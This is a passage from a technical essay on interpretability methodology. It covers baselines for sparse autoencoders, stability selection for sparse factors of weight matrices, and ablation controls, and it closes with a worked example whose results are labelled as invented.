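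The editing scores also have a high floor. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Half of the score measures whether other facts stay unchanged, which an SAE that changes nothing achieves automatically. A gap of 0.04 can therefore separate a working SAE from a useless one.

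These problems weaken the claim that random SAEs do as well as trained ones, but they support the narrower claim that the usual measures are poor evidence of real features. An experiment with 3,200 known features of varying frequency in 100 dimensions also supports the narrower claim. Three of the four SAE designs tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they randomise and measure different things. A random network has easily described features, but few that track a profession or a topic. A trained network contains information about professions whichever dictionary an analyst uses, and some of the 73,728 features in a random dictionary on Gemma will correlate with a given profession by chance. For a sparse factor, the equivalent of an untrained network is a comparison matrix, and the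 equivalent of a random dictionary is a set of random lists of neurons in the trained matrix, so a factor that beats one of these baselines may not beat the other.

### Which supports persist

If a list of neurons reflects the network, it should survive small changes to the procedure. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, make this idea precise for methods such as the LASSO. They run the method on many random halves of the data, typically 100, and count how often it selects each variable. They then keep the variables whose selection rate exceeds a cut-off π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. The expected number of wrongly selected variables satisfies

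```
expected false selections  ≤  q² / ((2π − 1)·p)
```

where p is the number of variables and q is the average number selected per run. With 3,072 neurons, 50 selected per run and a cut-off of 0.9, the limit is about one false neuron.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann took measurements of 4,088 genes from 115 bacterial samples, shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, and used the result to predict vitamin production. A LASSO tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Stability selection found four of the six real genes before any shuffled one. It found all six when each run also multiplied each gene's penalty by a random factor. This keeps an irrelevant variable from being chosen every time merely because it is correlated with relevant ones. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a variant that draws the half-samples in complementary pairs.

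Sill, Saadati and Benner (2015) used stability selection for sparse PCA in *Applying stability selection to consistently estimate sparse principal components*. They simulated 50 observations of 1,000 variables with one sparse direction. When the direction was strong enough for the number of variables it used, stability selection found those variables and almost no others, and did better than the plain LASSO and two refinements of it. When the variance along the direction was less than about six times the noise variance, roughly half of the selected variables were not part of the direction in most settings. A stable list can also be long. On gene data from brain tumours, their first component still had 2,035 genes.

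The method also applies to activation matrices if the analyst samples half of the documents each time rather than half of the tokens, since tokens from the same document are not independent. But the limit on false selections assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. Irrelevant neurons violate this assumption if some have larger activations than others or are correlated with relevant neurons.

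A weight matrix has no observations to resample, so the analyst has to vary the procedure instead:

- **The penalty.** Run the method over a range of limits, not just the chosen one.
- **The seed.** Use many random starting vectors as well as the leading singular vector.
- **The number of factors.** This matters only for methods that fit all factors together. With deflation, PMD's first ten factors are the same whether the analyst asks for ten or fifty.
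- **The form of the limit.** Replace the L1 limit with an L0 cap.

After matching factors across runs, the analyst can count how often each neuron stays in the same factor. Short lists share few neurons by chance. For example, two lists of 24 neurons drawn at random from 3,072 share 0.19 neurons on average.

### Stable lists that the penalty produces

Agreement between repeated runs can be weak evidence of structure in the network. PMD always returns the same factor when it starts from the leading singular vector, so repeated runs agree perfectly even on a matrix of random numbers. Random starts are a better test, but a random matrix can also have one best sparse factor that most starts reach. If a few neurons have much larger columns than the rest, almost every run will select them, whether or not their columns point in related directions. The analyst should therefore measure stability on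 the comparison matrices too, and count as evidence only the amount by which the network's stability exceeds theirs.

The matrix with one mechanism and five input neurons, (0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1), shows a subtler problem. A tight L1 limit and an L0 cap of two both select neurons 1 and 2 from nearly any start, so the list is stable even though it leaves out three of the five neurons. Varying the cap helps to expose this. The table shows how much of the matrix the best factor captures, with the cap in the four-neuron layer applying to both inputs and outputs:

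| Cap | One mechanism, five neurons | Four-neuron layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 11% |
| 2 | 74% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% |
| 4 | 99% | 80% |

In the four-neuron layer, raising the cap from one to two adds 34 points, but raising it to three adds only 9. A pair is a natural stopping point because the next neuron belongs to the other block. In the five-neuron matrix, the gains shrink steadily, from 49 points to 25, 16 and 9. No length is a natural stopping point, so the analyst's cap alone determines where the list ends.

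### Removing a factor from the model

Even a stable factor that outperforms every comparison matrix describes only the weights. To test whether the model depends on that factor, the analyst has to change the factor and run the model on inputs that were not used to find or name it.

One way to remove a factor is to subtract s·u·vᵀ from the matrix. Another is to leave the matrix as it is and hold the neurons' activity along v at its average. Apart from the use of the average, the two methods are equivalent for the first PMD factor when u has no limit, because then s·u = Wv. They can differ for later factors, which PMD fits to the matrix that remains after deflation. Changing the activity is safer for those factors, because the original matrix then determines how the output changes. A high AngD or VarA is a sign that the two methods may differ. With either method, the rest of the model should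 stay intact, since a pruned circuit can work in ways that the full model does not.

Damage from removing a factor is weak evidence on its own, because removing almost anything from a layer does some harm. The analyst needs to compare it with the damage from removing random factors that match the real one in the number of neurons, the size of their columns, how active they are, and how much removing the factor typically changes the layer's output. Without the last condition, removing the real factor may do more damage simply because it is larger. A second control keeps the same neurons but scrambles the entries of v among them. If removing the scrambled factor does as much damage, the list of neurons may be right, but their proportions in v have no support.

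The controls must also go through the same selection as the reported factor. An analyst who examines 20 factors and reports the most damaging should compare it with the most damaging of 20 random ones. With 199 such random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200.

An ablation test can also miss a real mechanism if other neurons supply the same information. Strengthening the factor is a useful second test, because those neurons do not hide the effect of an increase.

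The most demanding test is to use the interpretation to predict behaviour that the analyst has not yet examined. This test can fail only if the interpretation rules out some possible results, and a description that fits every text on which the factor is active rules out very few.

### One matrix through the whole sequence

Suppose the 768 by 3,072 matrix comes from a small trained language model. The analyst rescales the neurons to a common scale of activation, leaves the matrix uncentred, and runs PMD with a limit on the neurons only. One of the first 20 factors includes 24 neurons that are active after amounts such as "$3.5", and its output direction favours "million" and "billion". The analyst proposes that these neurons form a circuit that completes sums of money. The results below are invented.

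| Test | Imagined result | Result that would count against the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison matrices, 200 of each kind | The factor captures 0.40% of the squared weight; the best factor in any comparison captures 0.21% | One kind of comparison matrix often reaches 0.40% |
| Stability over penalties, seeds and both kinds of limit | 21 of the 24 neurons recur in 90% of runs; in comparison matrices, at most 9 do | Lists from comparison matrices are as stable, or the list grows steadily as the limit loosens |
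| Removal on new texts with dollar amounts | The log-odds of "million" fall by 1.2 | Little or no fall, and strengthening the factor has no effect either |
| Matched random factors | The largest fall is 0.3; with scrambled entries it is 0.5 | Random factors often cause a fall of 1.2 |
| Prediction: the same fall after "€3.5" and "£3.5", and none after "a city of 3.5" | Falls of 1.1 and 1.0, but also 0.9 for the city | No fall for euros or pounds |

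The first two tests take little computation and need no text except what is used to set the neurons' scale. If a factor fails either test, the inquiry should usually end. For example, if the matrices with random output directions had reached 0.40%, the 24 neurons might have nothing in common except large columns. Each neuron could still be important in the model, but the factor would not be evidence that they work together.

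A failure in the third or fourth test would be more damaging than one in the fifth. If random factors of the same size lowered the prediction of "million" just as much, the analyst would have no reason to connect these neurons with money, however sensible the list looked. In the imagined results, the factor passes the first four tests and half of the fifth. The model relies on it for euros and pounds, but also for the size of a city, so the factor seems to complete large numbers of any kind. The analyst can change the label to fit, but the city texts can't then serve as evidence for the new label, which needs a new prediction, such as a similar fall in texts about distances in space and none in texts about years.
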